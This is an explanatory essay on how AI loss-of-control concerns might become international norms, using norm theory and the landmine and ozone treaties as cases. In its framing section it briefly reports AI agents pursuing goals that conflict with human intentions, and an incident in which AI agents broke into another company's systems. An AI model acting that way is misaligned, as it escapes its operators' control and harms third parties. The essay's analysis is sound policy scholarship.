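# How AI loss-of-control risk moves onto the international agenda

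## What loss of control means and how international norms spread

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", in the words of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The UN General Assembly created this panel of 40 experts in August 2025 to assess the evidence on AI for governments. Governments have discussed the risk since 2023, first at a series of AI summits and later in the UN. They are mostly concerned about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and above all about AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight.

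Even if the danger is real, states may not accept duties because of it. States have neglected some well-documented dangers for decades and outlawed others within a few years. Political scientists who study international norms, the shared standards of proper behaviour for states, have tried to explain the difference.

### What the definition covers

The panel defines loss of control by what people can do, not by how much damage a system causes. An agent that nobody could shut down would therefore meet the definition even if it did nothing harmful. Because of the word "reliably", so would a system that operators can usually stop but cannot count on stopping. The definition leaves unclear whether people must have lost all three abilities, to direct, constrain and stop the system, or any one of them.

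Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, has named three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The goal and capability belong to the system, while the environment depends on whoever deploys it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on the circumstances of deployment because researchers still have a poor understanding of how a system's capabilities and propensities contribute. The panel's own brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers one possible route, in which capable agents have goals that conflict with human intentions. It does not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might occur. The panel declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will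 stay controllable.

Misuse of AI is a different problem from loss of control. A fraudster who gets what he wants from a model still controls it, and the harm comes from his purpose. The preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July lists malicious use by novices and the lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems as separate dangers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), had already advised the states negotiating the panel's mandate to define risk broadly enough to cover malicious use, loss of control and malfunction. Governments can fight misuse by limiting access to models and prosecuting those who abuse them, but neither step helps when an agent escapes an honest operator's control.

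Diplomats also speak of "human control" in the older debate on autonomous weapons, where they mean that a person should decide when a machine may use force. A weapon that selects and attacks its targets exactly as its commander wished raises that issue but is still under control in the panel's sense. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues reported in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that states in those discussions had struggled even to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A sentence about human control in a UN text may therefore concern only weapons, and it counts as evidence about loss of control only if the context shows that its drafters meant AI systems in general.

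### From a concern to a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", a definition most scholars in the field accept. A concern alone does not meet this definition. A minister who tells the UN that AI agents may escape human control has described a danger without saying who should do what about it, so another government can agree, change nothing, and face no disapproval.

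Observers recognise a norm by disapproval and by the excuses that disapproval prompts. When the United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took this as a sign that it recognised the emerging norm against landmines, since otherwise it would have had nothing to justify. They distinguish the existence of a norm from compliance with it, because a norm that scholars could detect only in behaviour could not explain behaviour. Norms also vary in strength, and may hold in one region but not another.

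A candidate norm is a rule that some actors propose but most states have not yet accepted, so it is more than a concern but not yet a norm. Some actors currently propose five such rules for loss of control.

| Candidate norm | Main addressees | What it would demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control | States and developers | Keep people able to direct and stop AI systems |
| Mandatory testing before release | Developers, under national law | Test frontier models for dangerous behaviour before the public can use them |
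| Incident reporting | Developers and governments | Tell an authority, and perhaps other states, about serious failures |
| Red lines | States and developers | Never allow certain listed uses or behaviours of AI |
| A ban on superintelligence | States and developers | Do not build AI that surpasses people at practically all intellectual work |

They commit governments to very different degrees. Almost any government can endorse human control as a principle, because the principle leaves open how much control is needed, who should exercise it, and what would count as a breach. A ban on superintelligence is more specific, though states would still have to agree on what counts as superintelligence, and the ban would mainly affect the few countries whose companies might build it. Incident reporting can borrow from practice in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, fields the Independent International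 Scientific Panel on AI has pointed to. The panel recommends none of the five. Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and its brief presents other industries' methods only as options.

### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the development of a successful norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. They derived the pattern from earlier research and illustrated it mainly with women's suffrage and the laws of war. Different actors, motives and mechanisms dominate each stage, and many norms never get past emergence.

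Norms emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, people or groups with strong views about how others in their community should behave. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The organisation promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protected the wounded and medical staff. Finnemore and Sikkink find the motives of such people very hard to explain without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. They add that many entrepreneurs still act in their own interests, which they have come to understand differently. Dunant and his colleagues had to win over commanders who regarded captured medics as spoils of war, and did so by arguing that protecting the wounded was compatible with the commanders' war aims.

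The mechanism at this stage is persuasion, and much of it is framing, which means presenting a problem so that people understand it as one kind of matter and not another. A new norm has to compete with norms and frames that people already hold, and this contest has begun for AI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to how the panel described an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The panel discussed it primarily as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model's goals were not those its makers intended, while the three critics see a failure of corporate oversight. If such incidents are ordinary corporate misconduct, liability law already offers a remedy, and the case for a new international norm about control becomes weaker.

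Entrepreneurs also need an organisational platform. Some build their own, as the founders of Greenpeace did, and others work through an existing organisation such as the UN or the World Bank, whose other purposes then shape the norm. International organisations often have leverage over weak or developing states, but campaigners can rarely coerce powerful states and have to persuade them. Anyone who wants to restrain frontier AI is in this position. Most norms must also become part of specific international rules or organisations before they can spread widely, because rules settle what counts as a violation. Women's suffrage was an exception, as it began to spread fast before any such rules existed.

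A norm passes from emergence to cascade at the tipping point, when enough states have adopted it for others to follow without much domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink say they cannot predict the exact number of states required, but that tipping seldom happens until a third of all states have adopted the norm. Suffrage campaigners needed more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 to 1930, to persuade twenty states, about a third of those then in existence; some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The landmine ban had the support of about a third of states in May 1997, months before most governments joined. Today, a third of the UN's 193 members would be 65 states. A third is a minimum, and reaching it does not guarantee a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars have no theoretical account of why tipping occurs and no criteria for predicting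 when it will.

Which states adopt a norm also matters. Critical states are those without which the norm would not achieve its aim. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A cascade needs some of the critical states but not all of them, and the landmine ban spread without the United States.

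Few states are critical to a norm about frontier AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. A small number of other countries may also be critical because they control essential inputs for AI chips. Sixty-five governments without frontier developers could pass the numerical threshold without changing how those developers behave. A norm about frontier AI would therefore be harder to establish without a great power's support than the landmine ban was.

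During the cascade, states adopt the norm quickly. Before 1930, countries introduced women's suffrage only under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after 1930 countries introduced it without any. States that have already adopted the norm now lead its spread, along with international organisations and campaign networks. They use what Finnemore and Sikkink call socialisation, which consists of diplomatic praise and censure, sanctions and incentives, and public monitoring of compliance. The Red Cross, for instance, turned to teaching soldiers the new rules and publicising violations. Governments respond partly because they want legitimacy abroad, which also strengthens them at home, where citizens judge their leaders by what other countries say about them. They also want to belong, and leaders like to be well thought of and to think well of themselves.

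Internalisation begins when people no longer argue about the norm. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote or whether medics deserve immunity in war. This happens mainly through professions and bureaucracies, whose training and daily routine turn compliance into habit. Motives matter less at this point, because officials have stopped weighing the alternatives. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that habit can also change norms more slowly, when regular joint work on technical matters builds trust and new procedures bring governments' views together without anyone having intended it. UN meetings on AI that decide little could have this kind of effect, though it would be hard to detect.

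### Which norms spread

The most specific hypothesis that Finnemore and Sikkink report, from Sikkink's work with the political scientist Margaret Keck, is that norms do well across cultures when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially if the causal chain between the act and the injury is short. The hypothesis also covers norms of legal equality. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance movement, which had many of the same organisers, never reached a tipping point. Loss of control fits the hypothesis poorly. The causal chain from a laboratory's training method to an injured person is long, running through an agent with an unintended goal, a safeguard that fails and an action that does damage, and the victims of the worst cases are hypothetical.

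New norms also spread more easily when they fit existing ones. The ban on chemical weapons drew strength from an older prohibition on poison. Such links are seldom obvious, so campaigners have to construct them. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They gained support once they spoke of mutilation and violence against women, which tied the issue to established human rights. Advocates of AI incident reporting can readily compare it to reporting in aviation, but advocates of a ban on superintelligence have to argue that AI research resembles something states have already agreed to forbid.

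New norms are also more likely to catch on after wars and depressions, which discredit the ideas blamed for them and set off a search for alternatives. Finnemore and Sikkink suspect that norms spread faster than they used to, partly because the growth of international organisations has created more occasions to negotiate them. The norm against violence against women went from emergence to cascade in under twenty years. Clear, specific norms should do better than vague ones, as should norms from countries that others admire. Governments that feel insecure about their standing should be the most eager adopters. One study they cite found that Japan, unsure of its role as an international leader, was more open than Germany to norms about refugees.

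None of these holds in every case. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, rejects any explanation based on the nature of the issue, because he thinks chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that states permit.

### Why most issues never start

These hypotheses concern norms that already have a campaign. Most grievances never get one, and the political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied why. *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (Carpenter, 2007) examines the stigma against children born of wartime rape. Human rights organisations had done little advocacy on the issue, even though these children are plainly innocent and vulnerable.

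Carpenter's answer centres on gatekeepers, leading organisations whose adoption of an issue makes others treat it as legitimate. Smaller groups, donors and diplomats take notice when a gatekeeper takes up a cause, and an entrepreneur whose cause is declined has no platform. To find out how such organisations choose, Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, held focus groups with practitioners in human security, which deals with threats to people rather than states. The participants mentioned the qualities of the entrepreneur and of the adopting organisation, as well as the wider political context. But when they judged particular issues, they far more consistently cited the attributes of the issue and relations among organisations within the network. An organisation therefore considers its partners and rivals as well as the merit of the issue.

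E-International Relations' *Review* of Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* lists attributes that help an issue win advocates' support, including an obvious victim, an obvious culprit, a credible solution and emotional appeal. Loss of control is weak on the first two, since the victims are mostly prospective and the culprit might be a company, a government or nobody in particular. But a hypothetical harm can evidently still get past the gatekeepers. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why humanitarian campaigners set out to ban autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist and which the public had barely heard of, rather than take up depleted uranium munitions or drones.

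Scholars disagree about how much power gatekeepers have. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that well-connected and wealthy organisations are often less able to set or vet agendas than Carpenter's account implies, and stresses that a wider community of professionals and organisations competes for control of issues. In AI, the UN's scientific panel is not a campaign group, but it has some of a gatekeeper's influence because it chooses which subjects receive a brief under the UN's name. Tucker and colleagues question this choice as part of their criticism, asking why the panel devoted its first brief to this incident and to agentic AI at all.

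### Thresholds and prediction

An issue that does attract a campaign may still stall for reasons unrelated to its merit. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which predates the literature on norms. His model covers choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will.

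If 100 actors have thresholds from 0 to 99, one at each value, the actor with threshold 0 acts without waiting for anyone else. That one participant is enough to bring in the actor with threshold 1, those two bring in the actor with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. Raising just one threshold, from 1 to 2, stops the process after the first actor, because everyone else now needs to see at least two participants before joining. This change raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51.

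In general terms, let F(x) be the share of actors whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process comes to rest where F(r) = r. The result depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, and above all on whether it has a gap near the current number of participants. Granovetter obtained similar jumps from an ordinary bell curve. With 100 people and an average threshold of 25, the number who end up joining climbs gradually to about six as the standard deviation rises to roughly 12.2. Just above that value, nearly everyone joins.

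Personal ties can affect whether an actor joins. Suppose an actor has a threshold of 50% and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. If 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined, an unweighted count falls short of the threshold. But if the actor has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them have joined, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the actor joins too. Among states, allies and neighbours may carry extra weight in the same way, which would be one reason some adoptions matter more than others.

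Diplomacy is looser than this model. States can adopt a norm in part, sign and then fail to ratify, or bargain over the text, and nobody can measure their thresholds. It is still impossible to tell how close a cascade is from the number of supporters at a given date, because that depends on which states would move next and what they are waiting for. A norm can stall for a long time even when many states sympathize with it, and it can spread quickly without most governments coming to believe in it. Finnemore and Sikkink's figure of one third is a pattern from past cases and not a constant, since nothing in the model makes that fraction special. Forecasts of whether states will accept a rule on AI by a certain year deserve little confidence, because one government changing its position could be decisive or make no difference.

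### Signs of standing

Observers can see the public record, and some entries in it require more of governments than others. Mentions in speeches require the least. When more leaders name loss of control at the General Assembly, it shows that the subject has become respectable, but a speech isn't binding. Wording in adopted texts means more because other governments have had to accept it. The exact terms matter. A resolution in favour of "safe" AI may concern bias or fraud, and a text that notes a risk commits its signatories to less than one that says what they shall do about it.

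When a forum holds votes, they show which states agree and which object. In the General Assembly each member has one vote, and resolutions need a simple majority, or two thirds of those present and voting on important questions such as peace and security, although the Assembly adopts many texts without a vote. Security Council decisions need the votes of nine of its fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them on matters of substance. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons work by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A majority in the Assembly can put its view on record over the objections of the leading AI powers, but its resolutions generally do not bind members. The Security Council can adopt binding decisions, unless the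 United States or China vetoes them.

Permanent bodies are a stronger sign than a single resolution, because a body with a mandate, a secretariat and a yearly report keeps its subject under discussion even when governments don't want to discuss it. Binding duties are the strongest sign. Tallberg and colleagues distinguish hard law, such as treaties, from soft law, such as declarations, guidelines and recommendations, and describe three ways in which legal rules on AI can arise. States can reinterpret an existing rule to cover AI, add provisions to an existing treaty, as they did for automated vehicles in the Vienna road traffic convention, or create a new framework. Even a treaty is incomplete evidence of a norm. It can bind only the states that join it, and how seriously they take it becomes clearer when one of them breaks it, from whether the others protest and whether the offender offers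 an excuse.

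## The landmine ban

An anti-personnel landmine explodes when a person touches it or comes close to it. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans these mines, five years after six organisations founded a campaign for such a treaty. Scholars often treat it as the model of a norm that spread fast. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Five European members left between December 2025 and February 2026, so the case is now also evidence of how well such a norm lasts.

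### Evidence from surgeons

Armies had laid mines since the Crimean War and the American Civil War, according to the campaign's coordinator in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*. States agreed on some limits in a 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the protocol mainly regulated how armies laid mines and did not cover civil wars.

Doctors then began to publish what they were seeing. In 1991 two Red Cross surgeons, Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver, described 757 mine patients in the *British Medical Journal*. Patients who had stepped on a buried mine usually lost a foot or a leg, and they needed more blood and more time in surgery than the other patients. In the same year Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights estimated that one Cambodian in 236 was an amputee. Most mine victims were civilians, and many were injured after the fighting had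 ended. Under Keck and Sikkink's hypothesis, this kind of harm is well suited to campaigning, because the victims are innocent and the causal chain is very short.

In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Between them, their members had fitted artificial limbs, cleared minefields and fought in a mined country, so officials could not easily dismiss them as uninformed. *The Landmine Ban and NGOs* says communications technology made such a coalition cheaper to build, especially for groups in the global South, and broke states' control of information about security.

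The Red Cross mattered even more as a gatekeeper. Governments regard it as the guardian of the laws of war, and it rarely campaigns in public. In February 1994 its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, called for a worldwide ban, and in late 1995 the organisation began an advertising campaign against mines.

Some of the numbers in circulation were unreliable. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the Norwegian Nobel Committee said in 1997 that there were probably more than 100 million mines in the ground. Nobody had counted them, and a year later the US State Department lowered its own estimate to between 60 and 70 million. The hospital records were much better evidence, and the case for a ban did not depend on the global total.

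### Who has to prove what

The laws of war weigh the suffering a weapon causes against military need, so suffering alone does not make a weapon unlawful. Armies had largely been left to judge that need themselves, and critics of landmines therefore had to prove that soldiers could do without them.

Richard Price argued in his 1998 article *Reversing the Gun Sights* that the campaign shifted the burden of justification onto governments. Once the civilian toll was on record, campaigners asked each government to explain in public why it needed mines. General staffs that had never had to defend the weapon now had to give reasons that outsiders could check. Price also described how campaigners linked the mine ban to older rules, especially the ban on weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and the taboo on chemical weapons.

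A 1996 Red Cross study, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, weakened the military's case for keeping landmines. In it, Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, examined how armies had used mines in 26 conflicts since 1940. He found that armies seldom marked and mapped minefields as the rules required, that mines often injured the side that laid them, and that mines had not decided the outcome of any of these wars. Dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed the conclusions. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led coalition forces in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

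The Red Cross study was a historical review by an organisation that already wanted a ban, and it did not test what mines add to a defence. A weapon can also be useful without deciding a war. But the campaign could succeed without proving mines worthless, because once officers disagreed in public, a minister could overrule the general staff without seeming reckless. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, counts a high level of policy uncertainty among the key ingredients of success for security campaigns, along with the possibility of reframing the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships. The Red Cross study helped create that uncertainty.

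This also made the ban vulnerable, because it rested partly on a judgement about how useful mines are in war, and a new war could change that judgement.

### Leaving the consensus forum

Governments first took the problem to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members met to review it in Vienna in autumn 1995 and in Geneva the following January and April. Decisions required consensus, so states that wanted to keep mines could veto anything stronger than they would accept. The amended protocol of 3 May 1996 covered civil wars and required armies to use mines that metal detectors can find. Mines laid outside marked and guarded areas had to destroy themselves after a set time. States could put off some of these duties for nine years. By then about forty governments had declared that they wanted a complete ban, which they could not get through the convention.

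Canada invited the supporters to Ottawa in October 1996. Fifty states took part in full and 24 observed, according to Global Rift. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed the meeting by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Most delegations had no warning of the invitation, and there was no agreed text yet.

Austria wrote a draft treaty, and 111 states discussed it in Vienna in February 1997. In April, 121 states met in Bonn to consider how to check compliance. More than 150 came to Brussels in June, where 97 signed a declaration in favour of a total ban. States negotiated the treaty in Oslo from 1 to 18 September.

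Once negotiations moved from Geneva to the Ottawa process, a reluctant government could no longer block the text for everyone and could only stay away. To take part fully in the Oslo conference, a state first had to endorse the Brussels declaration, so the states that settled the wording had already accepted a ban in principle. The conference rules also allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, which made a threat to hold out less useful even though the conference never had to vote.

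Governments that disliked this approach could support a US proposal, made in January 1997, to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, where Russia and China were also members. The proposal had some merit, since a treaty without the main producers and users might achieve little. But the Conference also works by consensus, and its members could not even agree to start negotiations. By the summer, the Ottawa process was the only one likely to produce a ban.

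### No exceptions at Oslo

The United States decided in August to come to Oslo after all, and asked for changes to the treaty. It wanted to keep its mines in South Korea and to exempt anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines. It also sought a delay before the main duties applied and a right to withdraw during a war.

The campaign opposed all exceptions, and the core group of governments, which included Austria, Canada, Norway and South Africa, held to that position. Granting an exemption for Korea would have made it hard to refuse one to other countries with dangerous borders. A rule without exceptions also makes violations easier to recognise, because nobody has to determine whether a mine's type or location was permitted. Public attention made concessions harder too. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had walked through a minefield in Angola that January, died the day before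 the conference opened.

Delegates gave the United States an extra day to find a compromise. On 17 September Clinton announced that it would not sign, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and they may not attach reservations. A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

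In October the Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to the campaign and Williams. Governments signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December.

### The adoption curve

The numbers allow a test of Finnemore and Sikkink's claim that the ban tipped in May 1997.

| Date | States | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | about 40 | Declared support for a ban |
| October 1996 | 50 | Took full part in the Ottawa conference |
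| May 1997 | about 60 | Supported a ban, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count |
| June 1997 | 97 | Signed the Brussels declaration |
| December 1997 | 122 | Signed the treaty |
| September 1998 | 40 | Ratified it, enough to bring it into force |
| Late 2025 | 166 | Belonged to the treaty |
| November 2026 | 162 | Belonged to the treaty |

In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, or 121 by Williams's count, but only three, including Canada, ratified it at once. Accounts sometimes confuse signing with ratifying. Finnemore and Sikkink, for example, write that 124 states ratified it that month. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

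The curve steepens where the theory predicts. The ban gained one or two supporters a month in the year before May 1997, nearly forty in the following two months, and about five a month from then until December. But other explanations fit the same numbers. The rows record different acts, from a statement of support to a signature, and the jump in June came at a conference where governments had something to sign. Many were probably in favour already, since more than 150 states had voted in December 1996 for a General Assembly resolution urging a binding ban, with none against. The two critical states also had domestic reasons to move when they did. Britain elected a Labour government on 1 May and France a left-wing majority on 1 June, for reasons unrelated to how many other countries had joined the ban, and both new governments backed it within weeks.

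Axworthy's deadline would have produced a late rush in any case, so the curve fits a threshold at one third but gives little reason to prefer that figure to a quarter, which supporters had passed by October 1996. The political scientist Margarita Petrova puts the start of the cascade earlier than the standard theory does. In her account of this treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, campaigners and leading states engineered it. She argues that early joiners wanted to be seen as leaders and responded to praise, while shaming mattered more for later ones.

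### Spreading without the great powers

Petrova also argues that great-power opposition helped the ban. Scholars usually say that a norm spreads either with the great powers' backing or despite their resistance, but she holds that some norms take off because of that resistance. In her account, middle powers such as Canada and Norway could lead only because Washington did not, and the American demands at Oslo gave other governments a chance to show independence. This explains the leading states' enthusiasm well, but it explains less well why dozens of small states with no such ambitions signed in the same week.

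The landmine ban was worthwhile even with partial membership. Many armies used mines, and each one that stopped spared people in the places where it would have laid them, whatever the United States or Russia did. Clearing mines and destroying stocks also helped even when only some countries did it. A norm on frontier AI would lack this advantage because only a few states are critical to it.

Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's yearly report, says that 94 member states have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Global Rift reports that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

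Outside the treaty, the record differs for production, trade and use. More than fifty countries once produced anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor listed twelve producers in 2025, and considered only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea to be actively producing or developing them. Open trade nearly stopped. Global Rift writes that even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years, but this overstates their restraint. Russia laid them in Chechnya, India and Pakistan mined their border in 2001 and 2002, and Myanmar's army has used them throughout the treaty's life. The description fits the United States better, but American restraint began before the treaty. American forces last used mines on a large scale in 1991, and Congress halted exports in 1992, the year the campaign for a ban began. The norm may have made it more awkward to resume, but in November and December 2024 the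 United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine.

Recent casualty figures are a poor measure of the norm against landmines. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). But Myanmar, which never joined the ban, had the most victims, and the Associated Press, in The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), attributes the rise in Syria to civilians returning to land that was mined during the war.

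### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty before 2025. That April, Latvia's parliament became the first to vote for withdrawal, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania notified the UN on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal took effect six months after notice, so the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

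All five border Russia, and all five cited the danger it has posed since invading Ukraine in 2022. The most detailed explanation concerns Finland and comes from *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). The main cause it finds is that the fighting in Ukraine changed Finnish assessments of Russian strategy and tactics. Other causes include political shifts in the United States and Finland, and Finland's demography and economy. The Finnish government no longer found the military judgement of the 1990s persuasive and believed it had met what Price calls the burden of proof.

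Finland is acting on the decision. Its forces plan to buy a million mines for about €100 million, with contracts expected by late 2027 and production from 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*). Lithuania also intends to make mines again, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

Ukraine, which joined in 2006, could not leave the treaty the same way, because the withdrawal clause keeps a country at war bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines gives the aggressor an unequal advantage. Landmine Monitor considers the suspension unlawful because the treaty has no provision for it and applies "under any circumstances". Canada and the UN also reject it, and Switzerland decided in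 October 2025 to object formally, according to Counter-IED Report. Landmine Monitor reports increasing signs that Ukraine has used mines, but cannot determine the scale. Ukraine also never finished destroying its old stocks, which it should have done by June 2010.

These events show that the states that felt most exposed never fully internalised the norm. Their officials were still weighing the alternatives. The five had also joined late, which is consistent with joining partly to conform with their neighbours. The Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012, the last EU countries to do so. Finland had kept more than 12,000 mines for training, one of the two largest such stocks among the treaty's members.

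But the norm has not collapsed. The five withdrew legally, giving notice, and Finland promises to use mines only in defence and to keep them in storage in peacetime. Governments don't usually offer such assurances about weapons that are widely accepted. UN officials and many delegations criticised the exits. *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a campaign group wrote to the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to try to stop the Finnish and Polish purchases. The departures have not led to a wider exodus. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed, and Lebanon has since joined. Sweden also remains a member, and FOI expects Sweden's strict reading of the treaty to complicate joint operations with Finnish forces that have mines again.

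## Protecting the ozone layer

An agreement to protect the ozone layer could achieve little without the main producers of ozone-destroying gases, because a few industrial countries made most of these gases and they spread through the whole atmosphere. The landmine ban, by contrast, helped people even where only some armies observed it. The main producing countries were among the first to join the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The United States was the second state to ratify it, and every member of the UN eventually did so. Scholars still disagree about whether scientists brought this about or governments simply worked out that joining was in their interest.

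### From a hypothesis to a stalemate

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers valued because they neither burn nor poison people. Companies used them in refrigerators and air conditioners, and most of all as propellants in spray cans. Molina and Rowland argued that CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then sets off a cycle of two reactions:

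Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can go on to destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet observed any such loss, and an executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a US Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative". American consumers acted on it anyway and soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, and Canada, Norway and Sweden introduced similar bans. Sunstein attributes the public reaction to the vividness of skin cancer and the small sacrifice of giving up spray cans. The case fits Keck and Sikkink's hypothesis only in part, since the harm was bodily but the causal chain from spray can to tumour ran through the stratosphere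 and took decades.

The European Community refused to match the American ban. CFC exports earned Britain much foreign exchange, and one of the largest producers, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), had great influence on the British government. European companies overtook American ones as sources of CFCs. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by 1984 world production had passed its level before the ban.

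In the treaty talks, the United States, Canada and several Nordic countries formed what diplomats called the Toronto Group, which wanted all countries to ban CFCs in non-essential sprays. The European Community instead proposed a cap on production capacity. Each side had already adopted the measure it proposed. A spray ban would have cost the Toronto Group's members almost nothing, while a capacity cap would have let European factories, which had spare capacity, increase production for years.

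### Vienna and Montreal

Because of this deadlock, the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs. Its 28 signatories agreed to cooperate on research, exchange information and keep negotiating a protocol with real controls. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by about 40% since the late 1950s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In 1986 a much broader assessment of the evidence by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) concluded that large losses of ozone would follow if CFC use kept growing.

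DuPont changed its position the same year and supported an international freeze on CFC emissions. Sunstein considers the reasons unclear but names several likely ones. The company had made progress on substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and it could expect to beat foreign competitors in a market for new chemicals. The American spray ban had also left it with less to lose. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join the agreement so that production would not simply move elsewhere.

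Serious negotiations began in December 1986. The United States asked for an eventual cut of 95%, and the European Community offered a freeze. The Reagan administration was divided, with its budget office opposing deep cuts and the EPA favouring them, until a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action.

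More than sixty countries met in Montreal on 8 September 1987. They agreed to freeze CFC consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. They also agreed to freeze consumption of three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) lists 24 states and the European Community as signing on 16 September. A year later the protocol had 46 signatories, far fewer than the 122 states that signed the landmine ban in two days.

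### How the treaty drew states in

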